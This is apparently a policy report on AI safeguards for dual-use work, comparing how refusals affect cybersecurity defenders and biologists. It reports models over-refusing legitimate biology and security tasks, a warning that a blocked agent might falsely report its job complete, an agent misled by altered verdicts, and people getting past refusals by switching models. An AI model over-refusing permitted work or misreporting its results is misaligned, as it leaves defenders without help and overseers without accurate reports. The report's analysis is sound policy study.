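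The agent could also mislead people. Bono altered some verdicts so that the agent called malicious emails harmless. Analysts who saw those verdicts missed 46% of the emails, compared with 17% in the group without AI. Microsoft ran this trial on its own product but published this weakness along with the gains.

The evidence on AI help is weaker for harder investigations. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an incident response agent on 475 real incidents and 319 false alarms. The agent recognised 97.1% of the incidents and dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms. Security analysts under time pressure typically recognise 85–90% of incidents, but none worked through these cases. The agent did worst on cases where someone had run a malicious file, because the available logs contained little about what happened inside the machine.

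At the university, Banstola and colleagues built an AI assistant that performs the lookups and drafts a report, and gave it to experienced analysts for four months. The analysts reused at least part of the draft in 91% of the 108 tickets studied. The researchers estimate that the assistant saved its heaviest users 30–50% of the time per ticket. The true saving could be quite different, because the researchers compared measured times with the analysts' own estimates of how long manual work takes, and the analysts chose which alerts to give the assistant.

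The analysts trusted the assistant's evidence more than its judgement, and kept its verdict in only 67% of the tickets. Of the 40 alerts it marked as uncertain, they closed 26 as harmless, often because of local knowledge. Fifteen of those alerts were about a tool that opens a path from the internet to a private machine. It is normal for students on a university network to set one up.

Only one public case includes a dollar figure. Anthropic reported in May that Claude Mythos Preview "helped to detect and prevent" a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer at a partner bank, after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Anthropic doesn't explain what the model did or whether the bank's usual checks would have caught the fraud, so losing the model's help could have cost anywhere from nothing to the full $1.5 million.

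A restriction would leave much of this help in place. Sorting phishing reports and looking up addresses are routine defensive tasks, so they would be allowed under reading B, except when blocked by mistake. Even reading A would not have affected the university's assistant, which ran mostly on a small open-weight model on a single machine inside the operations centre. Defenders would lose more where they need a strong model to read exploit code or unfamiliar malware. The best evidence for that loss is still Hugging Face's own estimate that the work took hours instead of days.

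### When the defender is an AI agent

If a model refuses a request, a person can reword it, try another model or do the work by hand, but an AI agent investigating on its own may have none of these options unless its programmers provided them.

Small refusal rates also add up over a long task. If a safeguard blocks a share r of requests at random, a task of n requests has a (1 − r)ⁿ chance of finishing without a block. At a 1% refusal rate, that chance is about 37% for a task of 100 requests. A human analyst would hit one block on average and work around it, but an agent that stops at the first block would leave nearly two thirds of such tasks unfinished.

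In practice, blocks cluster in particular investigations, because the requests in one investigation tend to contain the same attack material. Many investigations would probably run into no blocks, while the few most likely to involve a real attacker would run into them at almost every step, as happened to Hugging Face.

An agent keeps earlier commands, files and answers in its working text, so one piece of malware can trigger a classifier again at later steps. Any refusal stays there too, and the results of Yang and colleagues suggest that this makes further refusals more likely. Programmers usually tell such an agent in its standing instructions that it is an authorised security tool. In the competition data, statements like that were associated with more refusals, although newer models may react differently.

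Campbell and colleagues warn that a blocked agent might report its job as complete. This is still untested, and good design can reduce the risk. The university's assistant reports a run as failed if it takes too long, and analysts can inspect every step. It only gathers evidence, so a failed run wastes time but changes nothing on the network.

An agent that is supposed to shut out an intruder by itself has much less room for failure, because if a safeguard blocks it at night or on a weekend, the intruder keeps working until a person notices. The attack on Hugging Face spread over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day.

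## Training security staff and students

Even a prompt alert is of little use if the person who receives it can't recognise the attack. Security workers learn to recognise attacks largely by carrying them out on purpose-built systems, so a biology-style restriction would affect training too.

### Practising attacks to learn defence

The most common exercise is capture the flag. Organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness in a program, website or file, and players submit it to prove they got through. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) traces the format to the DEF CON hacker conference in the mid-1990s. Universities and companies now use it for courses, staff training and skill tests. In one version, players solve separate puzzles for points; in another, each team runs its own services while attacking the other teams'. Some puzzles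 are investigative, such as reconstructing events from network traffic, but in most of the usual categories the player has to break something.

These exercises let learners practise attacks legally. They also reflect how attack and defence draw on the same knowledge. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* compares this to medicine, where teaching doctors to treat poisonings also teaches them how to poison.

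Students practise defending in competitions such as the US collegiate one that Campbell and colleagues studied. Many courses also give each student a practice machine or a small isolated network to break into.

Simulated phishing trains ordinary employees. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a programme that sent each employee one fake phishing email a month for a year. Anyone who clicked the link or gave away information immediately got a follow-up message about the mistake. A convincing fake email would work just as well for a criminal, so a policy that blocked all dual-use work (reading B) would probably block requests for help writing one.

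Training would lose little, because security teams can reuse old templates and what the training teaches seems to matter a great deal. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2017 experiment with 355 university students and staff. The response rate to phishing was 7.5% after mindfulness training and 13.4% after rule-based training. Newer methods may do better still. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) reports a small pilot in which people who took customised training scored 93.3 on average, compared with 85.3 for a commercial course and 82 for no training.

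### One lesson, three questions

A beginners' puzzle in a national Austrian competition features a feedback service called CorpoFeed, whose program contains a function it never runs. In puzzles of this type, the program copies a visitor's message into a fixed space in memory without checking its length. It also stores in memory the address of the code to run after it has handled the message. A message that is too long overwrites this address, and the program usually crashes. If the message replaces the stored address with that of the unused function, the program runs that function and reveals the flag.

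Suppose a student gives a model the code of such a program and asks three questions. Reading A, which blocks nearly the whole topic, would treat them differently from reading B:

| Question | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the program crash when I send a long message? | Block | Allow, as ordinary debugging |
| What should I send to make it run the hidden function? | Block | Block, as exploit development |
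| How do I fix the program? | Block | Allow, as repair of a known flaw |

The second question is the one that teaches the student why the crash matters. It also falls into two of Anthropic's July categories, which class courses and certifications as benign but exploit development as high-risk. A developer could try to exempt practice programs, but an attacker could then pass off a real program as homework.

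Reading B would also block the first question if the student asked the model to find the vulnerability rather than explain the crash. Blocking the second question could affect the third, because the blocked question would stay in the conversation.

### What AI tutors have achieved

*Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on AI tutoring in security. It reports on 309 students in a 15-week course at a US university in spring 2025. Capture-the-flag challenges made up 80% of the grade, and students could ask an AI tutor for help at any time. The tutor ran on GPT-4o and was instructed to guide students with questions instead of giving answers.

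The students sent 142,526 queries. In about a third, they asked the tutor to check or fix something, and in only 3.5% they asked for a complete solution. Roughly 59% of the conversations were in four modules on basics, such as the Linux command line and how processors work. Reading B would allow most of that help. The other 41% were in the modules on web security, network security, cryptography, reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does) and memory flaws, where many more questions would be dual-use.

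Classifiers could also block harmless questions in those modules. By default, the tutor sent the student's latest saved file and recent terminal history with every query. A student who asked what an error code meant might therefore send a half-written exploit too, and that could get the question blocked, as happened to Hugging Face's investigators.

Tompkins and colleagues can't show that the tutor improved anyone's results, because they had no comparison group without it. They also measured completed challenges, not learning. Students completed the challenge in 94.6% of conversations with up to three queries, but in only 87.5% of the long ones in which they mainly pasted in code and errors. This gap probably reflects differences between the students more than the tutor's effect, since someone with one specific question is often close to a solution already.

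Of the 293 students surveyed, 55.6% agreed that the tutor helped them understand concepts, but most of those who could compare it with human teaching assistants rated it worse. More than half stopped using it or used it less during the semester, most commonly because it was bad at the harder challenges. GPT-4o is now an old model, so a current one might be much more useful in the modules that reading B would affect most.

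Safeguards have already hindered some learners. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 players in a 24-hour capture-the-flag event, most of them undergraduates. Several players said that refusals on ethical grounds were the most frustrating part of using the AI. People with little AI experience made up just over half of the participants, but their logs contained 91% of these refusals. One refusal came after a player simply asked for a target's social security number. Autonomous agents using the same models on the same challenges didn't run into this problem, so the way beginners phrased their requests may have caused much of it.

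Tang and colleagues also saw that players can easily get results without learning much. Most had planned to work through problems with the AI, but under time pressure the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask for a solution. Players rejected fewer than 1% of the commands the AI suggested. A few beginners did use the AI to learn. One kept asking it for explanations and came second among the players with no prior experience.

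In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed a single novice, who was one of the two researchers, for almost a year. The novice found that an AI hacking framework made it easier to get started because it provided an overview and some structure.

None of these studies tested whether learners did better when they no longer had the AI. *Integrating Generative AI in Cybersecurity Education* (2025), a case study of classroom use, leaves long-term effects on competence to future research.

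Trials in other subjects give conflicting answers:

- In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students did a programming task with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.89 on average, compared with 0.69. But they did worse on a quiz about the material, both straight afterwards (0.41 against 0.53) and two days later (0.39 against 0.52).
- Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Those with access to AI did better on a test without it, and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The advantage faded for students who had let the AI do the writing.

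If the same is true in security, a student loses little when a model refuses to write an exploit for them, and might even learn more. A good tutor would also refuse, but would then offer a hint. Reading B would block hints about exploitation as well as finished exploits.

### The shortage of security skills

Losing training matters more if defenders are short of skilled people. In the largest recent survey, ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), 59% of respondents reported critical or significant skills needs on their teams, up from 44% a year earlier. ISC2, a professional body that sells security certifications, surveyed 16,029 people in July and August 2025.

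ISC2 used to estimate how many more workers the field needed, but dropped the figure in 2025 because respondents now considered missing skills more important than missing staff. Its 2024 study put the workforce at 5.5 million, and 67% of respondents reported a staff shortage, according to ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic* (2024). A smaller survey, SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), also identifies skills as the bigger problem. Of the organisations surveyed, 60% said their teams lacked the right skills, and 27% reported breaches that they tied directly to such gaps. SANS sells security training, so it benefits from this conclusion, as does ISC2.

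Surveys like these are good evidence of how security workers see their own teams and whether that view is changing, but they can't show how many attacks better training would have stopped. They also don't show that more training would close the gap, because money is a large part of the problem. In ISC2's survey, 30% blamed skills shortages on a lack of suitable candidates, and 29% said they didn't have the budget to hire enough people. The survey mostly leaves out people trying to enter the field, since only 5% of respondents were junior staff and 3% were out of work.

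Hiring figures suggest that many newcomers would struggle to find a job even with the right training. *The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026) cites data from the recruitment company CyberSN showing that security job postings fell to a four-year low in 2026. In the G7 countries, senior roles grew by 65% and junior roles by only 5.9%, according to SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026). Restrictions that cause beginners to miss some training can't weaken defence much if nobody would have hired those beginners.

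A restriction would make it harder to practise AI skills, which are in the shortest supply. ISC2's respondents most often named AI as the skill their teams needed (41%). In a Cisco survey that SC Media cites, employers had most trouble finding junior candidates with hands-on experience of AI agents. People could still practise with agents on allowed tasks or with older models, but they wouldn't learn how the strongest models behave in a penetration test.

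### Learners without an employer

One objection to relying on verified access is that it would fail first in training, because students, career changers and people in poorer countries often have no employer to vouch for them. Whether they qualify depends on each programme's rules, but many people clearly learn outside a job. Schachner and Wachter surveyed 29 people who had tried the Austrian competition's challenges and found that 93% had taught themselves at least in part, 55% had some formal education in the field and 31% had learned at work. The sample is small and came from the competition's chat server, where keen amateurs are probably overrepresented.

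The objection is weaker for students on a course, because a university can confirm who is enrolled. Competition organisers could vouch for others. Xi and colleagues run an AI-assisted contest for teams in North America, the Middle East and North Africa, and India. They already require complete AI conversation logs or agent records before awarding points, so they could also check how players had used their access. Mainly, people who study alone would be left out. There is very little evidence either way for poorer countries. A third of ISC2's respondents were in the United States and 1% were in Nigeria. Nobody appears to have counted how many learners have applied for verified access and failed.

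Learners are also the group developers have least reason to trust. Schneier on Security argues that doctors and engineers rarely misuse what they know because their long training also teaches them professional ethics, but a first-year student hasn't had that training yet.

Beginners have plenty of other material. The course that Tompkins and colleagues studied, for example, came with recorded lectures and 396 graded challenges. Students completed the Linux challenges in 99% of their conversations with a model from 2024, so a better model could hardly have raised that figure, but the rate was only 80.4% in the module on memory flaws. Tang and colleagues' agents also depended on the model when they worked alone on a difficult set of challenges, solving 48.5% on average with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 14.7% with the older Haiku 3.5.

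Advanced material may also become harder to find. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who leads the company's attack simulation work, expects experts to share new techniques mostly in private groups, partly because AI models learn from what experts publish. He thinks the basics will stay public but newcomers will find it harder to enter the field. A strong model could help them catch up, unless a restriction stopped it from discussing those techniques.

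The learners who would lose most are therefore probably those who have outgrown the beginners' material but have no employer or school to vouch for them. Most beginners can learn the same things elsewhere, and most advanced learners with a security job could apply for verified access. Nobody knows how large the group in between is, or how many of its members would go on to do defensive work. Until someone measures that, training should rank below vulnerability finding, patching and incident response in any estimate of what defenders would lose.

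## Whether biology has a comparable defensive demand

Each of the security tasks examined so far has a rough counterpart in biology. Scientists study how pathogens, the organisms that cause disease, attack the body. They also develop vaccines and drugs, trace outbreaks and train people to work safely in laboratories. According to Premise 5, none of this creates a defensive demand as large and urgent as the one in security. If the premise is wrong, much of the case for looser rules in security also applies to biology.

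### The two fields task by task

Nobody appears to have counted how many people in either field need dual-use help, so the column on that question is a judgement based on who does the work.

| Security task and its nearest match | Who needs dual-use help | From knowledge to protection | Whether one fix protects everyone | Physical work in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws; studying pathogens | Security: anyone who reviews code, including volunteers. Biology: specialists, mostly in equipped laboratories | Security: days to months. Biology: usually years | Security: yes, wherever people install it. Biology: no, since nobody can edit a virus that is already spreading | Security: none. Biology: growing and testing organisms |
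| Finding software flaws; testing DNA-order screening | Biology: a small circle of researchers and companies | Biology: weeks to months | Biology: yes, at companies that screen orders and update their software | Biology: little |
| Writing patches; developing vaccines and drugs | Security: maintainers and vendors. Biology: drug companies, universities, public institutes | Security: hours or weeks to write, then time to install. Biology: about a year at best, usually many | Security: yes, on each updated machine. Biology: partly, since protection varies and can fade | Security: none. Biology: manufacture, trials, delivery |
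| Incident response; outbreak analysis | Security: most large organisations. Biology: health agencies and some laboratories | Security: hours or days. Biology: days or weeks | Security: mainly one organisation. Biology: possibly a whole population | Security: little. Biology: sampling, tracing and isolating people |
| Security training; laboratory training | Security: students, staff and many self-taught learners. Biology: mostly people at an institution | Both: months or years | Does not apply | Security: a practice computer. Biology: a supervised bench |

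The clearest difference between the two fields is the number of defenders they need. Every organisation that runs software has to defend it, while one health agency can trace an outbreak for a whole country. In May 2026, hantavirus, which people usually catch from rodents, caused a deadly outbreak on the cruise ship MV Hondius. About 100 staff at the CDC, the US public health agency, worked on monitoring the passengers, according to a news summary by KFF Health News (2026). ISC2 put the cybersecurity workforce at 5.5 million. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one covers a single agency's response to a small outbreak and the other covers a whole profession, many of whose members never need dual-use help. But even 200 teams the size of the CDC's would total only 20,000 people.

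Outbreak analysts also do much of their work with data that wouldn't help an attacker. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes AI models that monitor genetic data for signs of a new pathogen and combine it with case data to predict how an outbreak will spread. Harvard's Belfer Center has proposed a national system that would also use wastewater, air samples and hospital records. A rule that blocked all dual-use work (reading B) would still allow most of this work.

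Tight restrictions on AI help with biology would still block some questions that matter in an emergency. During the hantavirus outbreak, scientists checked whether the virus was mutating to become more contagious. To do this, they had to know which changes to look for, and anyone trying to make the virus more contagious would want the same information. Hugging Face's investigators had a similar problem when they had to show a model real attack code.

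Training in biology differs from training in security because much laboratory work is manual. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which novices tried virology-related laboratory procedures with or without a language model from mid-2025. The model made no statistically significant difference overall, but there were signs of gains on some steps, and so many people in both groups failed to finish that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A security student can type a model's suggestion into a practice machine and see at once whether it works, whereas a biology student has to learn to do the step by hand. Blocking AI help therefore probably takes away less of the training in biology than in security.

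### Testing the screening of DNA orders

Testing the software that screens DNA orders looks a lot like penetration testing. Companies that make DNA to order use this software to compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, so that nobody can simply buy what they need for a weapon. Like other software, it can have gaps.

Nabi's *Biodefense blind spot* recounts that in October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could design dangerous proteins that evaded screening. The study appeared in *Science*, and according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, only some of the screening systems missed the altered sequences. The researchers shared the problem with screening providers before publishing and worked on the repair, and improved software closed much of the gap.

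This is very close to how security researchers disclose a vulnerability. Once somebody has written the better software, copying it costs almost nothing, and it protects people who have never heard of it. But like a patch, it does nothing at a company that doesn't install it or doesn't screen orders at all.

A biology-style block would hinder this work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every sample of a task about getting around DNA-order screening. The task was meant to hide a malicious purpose, so the refusals were reasonable. But someone testing a screening system would have to ask for much the same thing.

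The loss is real but affects few people. The Microsoft researchers also used specialised protein-design tools, which a block on general-purpose models wouldn't have affected. These two examples support the claim that biology has some defensive work of the same kind as security, but they don't show that it has nearly as much.

### What faster vaccine design would have saved in 2020

Moderna's covid vaccine contains mRNA, a genetic instruction that cells use to make the virus's spike protein. The immune system learns from that protein to recognise the virus. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health designed the vaccine very quickly, but most people waited about a year or more for a dose.

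| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese scientists share the virus's genome | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and its partners settle the vaccine's design | 2 |
| 7 February | Moderna finishes the first batch for trials | 27 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose | 65 |
| 27 July | The final trial, with about 30,000 volunteers, begins | 198 |
| 18 December | The US regulator authorises the vaccine | 342 |

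Design took two of the 342 days. The rest went on manufacturing, safety checks and waiting for volunteers to catch covid, because the final analysis needed enough infections to compare the vaccinated group with the placebo group. It used 196 cases. If an AI model had produced the same design instantly and everything else had taken as long, the regulator would have authorised the vaccine two days earlier, on 16 December.

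Getting a vaccine out two days sooner can still save many lives in a pandemic. Covid vaccines are estimated to have prevented more than ten million deaths in their first year. At ten million a year, making every vaccine and the whole roll-out two days earlier would have saved about 55,000 more lives. Removing a small share of the delay in biology can therefore matter more than removing a large share of the delay for most software patches.

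Moderna's two days also understate how long design takes. Scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses, including MERS, and had already worked out how to hold the spike protein in a useful shape. For a virus without that groundwork, AI help with the underlying research might save months or years. Requests for that help are also the most likely to look dangerous, because they concern how a virus enters cells or escapes the immune system.

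Biological defense is sometimes limited by something other than knowledge, though. CDC officials stressed in May that scientists had studied hantavirus for decades, yet the United States had no licensed vaccine when passengers on the MV Hondius fell ill. A better AI model wouldn't raise the low commercial demand for a vaccine against a rare disease, or make it easier to run a large trial when few people catch it.

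A software patch doesn't need a trial with 30,000 volunteers. AI systems can write one within an hour, and a maintainer can test and publish it the same day. If a patch takes two weeks to write by hand and a careful operator installs it the day after release, an AI model that writes it in an hour cuts the total wait by about 93%.

The same help makes little difference to an operator as slow as the average health care organisation, which takes 491 days to patch, longer than Moderna's vaccine took to go from a genome to an authorisation. Software's speed advantage therefore depends heavily on people using it. But an operator can usually patch faster if it wants to, whereas a vaccine maker has to wait for trial volunteers to catch the disease.

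### Vaccine questions that models blocked

A few reports describe AI safeguards hindering vaccine work. In a forum discussion from May 2026, *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, a user described asking Claude about hantavirus during the outbreak. Claude answered questions about the virus itself, but its safeguards flagged the chat when the user asked about developing a vaccine, and the same thing happened in a new session.

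This probably did no harm, because there is no sign that the user was working on a vaccine. But it suggests that the safeguards reacted to the more useful of the two topics. A vaccine developer has to discuss how to grow, alter or imitate a virus, while a worried traveller mainly wants to know about symptoms.

In the second case, a scientist wanted to design a vaccine for Lassa fever, a viral disease that spreads in West Africa, after Nigeria's government had called for research on it. The scientist, whose laboratory works with phages (viruses that infect bacteria), planned to use the genomes of local strains to choose parts of the virus for the vaccine. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their help. The Chinese model DeepSeek helped much more, and the scientist now has designs ready for the laboratory.

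The switch to DeepSeek kept the delay short, as the switch to GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face. Nobody knows yet whether the designs are any good. Even if a stronger model would have produced better designs, the vaccine would still need years of testing. Neither case comes close to refuting premise 5, which would take evidence such as a laboratory losing weeks during an outbreak because a model refused to help. But the cases do show that the demand exists, and that some of it comes from places where a serious disease is endemic and research money is short.

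### What the refusal benchmarks found

Two benchmarks from July 2026 give a better idea of how often safeguards block legitimate biology. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 107 research tasks written by 14 experts. Of these, 61 are routine tasks adapted from published studies, such as a request for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. The other 46 are fictional requests that sound ordinary but hide a hazard in the attached data. In one, the agent is asked how to produce the protein described in a file, and it can discover that the protein is a toxin only by inspecting the file.

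They ran every task three times on each of 16 combinations of model and agent software, for a total of 5,136 runs. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the tasks with a hidden hazard. Nearly all of them refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Anthropic's Opus models refused both kinds most often.

The two refusal rates rose and fell together across the combinations, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that the safeguards react mainly to wording. The routine tasks were full of words such as "pathogen", which the experts had deliberately avoided when writing the hazardous ones. The gap between the two kinds of task also grew as the biosafety level (the grade of containment a laboratory needs) rose from 1 to 3. Scientists who study dangerous organisms are therefore probably worse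 off than the average biologist.

Most of the refusals came from filters that the provider runs separately from the model. With GPT-5.5, the filter stopped 40% of routine tasks and the model itself refused only 4%. Wintermute and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether each task was safe instead of carrying it out. The filters left few runs to compare, but GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok caught 14.5–19.6% of the hidden hazards this way, up from 13%. Some of the improvement may just be greater caution, because in one set-up GPT-5.5 itself also turned down 20% of the routine tasks.

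The routine tasks use methods that scientific journals had published, so they measure how much stricter the safeguards are than the journals, but publication doesn't guarantee that the tasks are harmless. Some of the researchers work at LatchBio, which sells software to biologists and so has an interest in looser safeguards. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle, one of the researchers from outside the company, on bioengineering with AI: "my daily experience is one of frustration." The tests didn't include Fable 5.

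BioTIER, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, uses direct questions instead of long tasks. Fifteen experts wrote 542 prompts and sorted them into three groups:

- 249 cover the most dangerous topics, which models should refuse to discuss with general users.
- 149 cover dual-use research, which models should discuss only with verified scientists.
- 144 cover harmless biology, which models should always discuss. Ten of the 24 themes in this group lie close to a dangerous topic.

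Marshall and colleagues gave each prompt to 52 models ten times. On the 398 prompts that models should refuse to answer for the general public, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%.

The wrong refusals by those two models clustered in themes close to dangerous topics. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* treats this as fairly good news, since it means the models err on borderline questions and don't refuse biology indiscriminately. That is right for biology as a whole, where a student who asks about photosynthesis will hardly notice the safeguards. But most questions from people who defend against pathogens are borderline, so the wrong refusals fall mainly on them.

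BioTIER also leaves out much of what those defenders lose. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a new model, describes the 149 dual-use prompts as concerning "legitimate but exploitable research". The benchmark counts a refusal of these prompts as correct, on the assumption that the user is a member of the public. A model with a perfect score would therefore refuse an unverified virologist who asked about general methods of virus engineering. This is a sensible way to score a public model, but it means the measured rate of wrong refusals can be zero while the loss to pathogen research is large.

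The errors seem avoidable. Between May and July, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5% of the risky prompts to 73.5%, while the share of harmless ones it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. A developer could presumably do the same in security. That would reduce the harmless work that a strict rule blocks by mistake, but not the work it blocks on purpose.

### Medicine is a much larger field than pathogen defence

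The comparison so far has been with defence against pathogens, whether natural or deliberately released. Most medical research has a different aim. Cancer and heart disease aren't caused by an attacker, and a scientist looking for a new blood pressure drug isn't defending anyone the way a security analyst is. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 models, makes a similar distinction by basing its harmless prompts on targets for human medicines and a separate set on proteins linked to pathogens.

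A biology-style restriction doesn't preserve this distinction, because a developer can't block molecular design for weapons without also affecting it for medicines. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating the toxic parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. A request to study those parts could look like work on a poison.

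Restrictions on AI help with biology also block valuable work. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had successfully designed protein binders, molecules that attach to a chosen protein, against 14 targets. Designing a binder is an important step in developing many drugs, but Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that general users of Anthropic's most capable model couldn't use this ability.

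Cancer kills nearly ten million people a year. If a new treatment would prevent one in a hundred of those deaths, each month of delay would result in roughly 8,000 more deaths. Few software flaws have done comparable harm to people's health, although some have caused enormous financial losses.

The calculation assumes that a block on one company's models delays the treatment by a whole month, which is far from certain. Drug development usually takes ten years or more, most candidates fail in trials, and AI can do little to speed up a trial that has to follow patients for years. Researchers also have substitutes. A spring review by NTI (2026), an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes an active supply of open-source tools, including Boltz-2 for predicting protein structures and RFdiffusion3 for designing proteins. A drug company can run these itself, but it would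 lose a strong general model's help in choosing targets, planning experiments and interpreting results.

Even with a large discount for these points, blocking drug research could easily do more harm than blocking security work. Nobody has measured either harm, but sick people far outnumber the victims of any software flaw, and drug research goes on every day, not only during outbreaks. This weakens the usual version of premise 5, that a wide block does little harm in biology because biologists have nothing urgent to defend. People who argue this overlook most of those who would benefit from the research.

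### Research that could be defence or attack

The obvious remedy, allowing the medical and defensive part of biology and blocking the rest, would be difficult to apply. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows why with five cases in which scientists reached Claude from regions where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, and doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm.

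In one case, researchers asked an AI model for help with a grant application for gain-of-function work, which gives an organism a new or stronger biological property. They planned to study changes that would help chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. Such research could help vaccine developers prepare, but it could also produce a more dangerous virus. Anthropic's classifier blocked the request, and the company became more worried when it saw that a military research institute would host the work. Later documents from the same project described the changes as a loss of function.

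By contrast, the company's safeguards allowed a proposal about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. One user had Claude Opus 5 draft the whole application in about an hour. The aim was to identify a gene that the virus uses to disable an immune defence and to show that removing the gene weakens the virus. The classifier allowed this because the stated aim was a weaker virus, but Anthropic points out that the same finding is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to disable that defence.

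A third researcher used Claude to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models kept the researcher on two of its weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, for thousands of messages. Anthropic judges that these two models gave mostly clerical help. Anthropic wanted that result in this case, but an honest flu researcher without verified access would also get mostly clerical help.

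The other two cases were about venoms and toxins, mostly with a medical goal such as new painkillers. The models' classifiers allowed most of the work because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons.

It is hard to tell from these cases how common misuse is. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who reviewed the findings before publication, told The New York Times that they were real-world evidence of bad actors covertly trying to use advanced AI (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). The findings are better evidence that scientists at suspect institutions want the models than that anyone was building a weapon.

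The cases also show a difference from security that counts against premise 5. A developer can split much security work by task, as reading B does, but much pathogen research can't be split this way because the same experiments may support both a vaccine and a weapon. A virologist under reading B therefore loses help with the central part of the job. Fewer people in biology need dual-use help for defence, but each of them probably loses more when a developer blocks it.

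Anthropic concludes that it can safely provide its strongest biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users, and it has begun to do this with its Life Sciences Verification Program. Such programmes would suit pathogen research better than most security work, because dangerous organisms are usually kept in laboratories that somebody already inspects, while a volunteer software maintainer may have no employer.

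### The version of premise 5 that survives

Premise 5 combines several claims that need different answers. The claim about numbers holds up well. On an ordinary day, far more people need dual-use AI help to defend software than to defend against pathogens, and they work in many more organisations. An equally broad restriction would therefore interrupt more defensive work in cybersecurity than in biology.

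In most cases, AI can remove much more of the delay from fixing software than from developing a biological defence, because a software fix needs no trial or factory. The exceptions are DNA-order screening, a biological defence that is itself software, and organisations that take a year or more to install a patch.

The claim about urgency does not hold during an outbreak. A pandemic can kill thousands of people a day, and the few laboratories working on it may need the very help that the rule blocks. Pathogen defence has long quiet periods and rare emergencies in which each lost day is extremely harmful, so an average over ordinary months understates the harm a block could do. So far there is no public case of a blocked request delaying an outbreak response, but the strictest biology safeguards have existed only since June 2026.

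It is defensible to say that, outside emergencies, demand for dual-use help with defence is larger and more widespread in security than in biology, and that this help turns into protection faster. That is enough to explain why applying the biology rule to security would disrupt many more defenders. The broader claim, that biology has less to lose from a wide block, is wrong once medicine is counted. The narrower claim is no reason to think that the biology rule does little harm, and a security professional can argue for looser cyber rules without believing that it does.

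## What verified access, weaker models and open models would give back

When a developer blocks a defender's request, the defender can prove who they are and apply for looser safeguards, use a weaker model, or download an open-weight one. Premise 3 is that these substitutes are worse, and how much worse depends mainly on the task. They seem to recover most of the lost help with finding flaws, but they recover much less of the help with developing exploits unless the defender gets verified access. Who can get that access varies by developer.

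### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI opened its verified-access scheme in February 2026 to judge dual-use requests partly by who was asking (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Individuals could verify their identity automatically, and a limited set of organisations got more permissive models.

In April OpenAI said it was scaling the scheme up to "thousands of verified individual defenders and hundreds of teams" (OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026)). That was a target, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many people it has approved since. Most of the first 17 organisations it named were large, and eight were banks or investment firms (OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026)).

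In the April expansion, OpenAI also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse security work less often and to analyze compiled programs without their source code. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, GPT-5.6-Cyber in August and GPT-6 Cyber in November.

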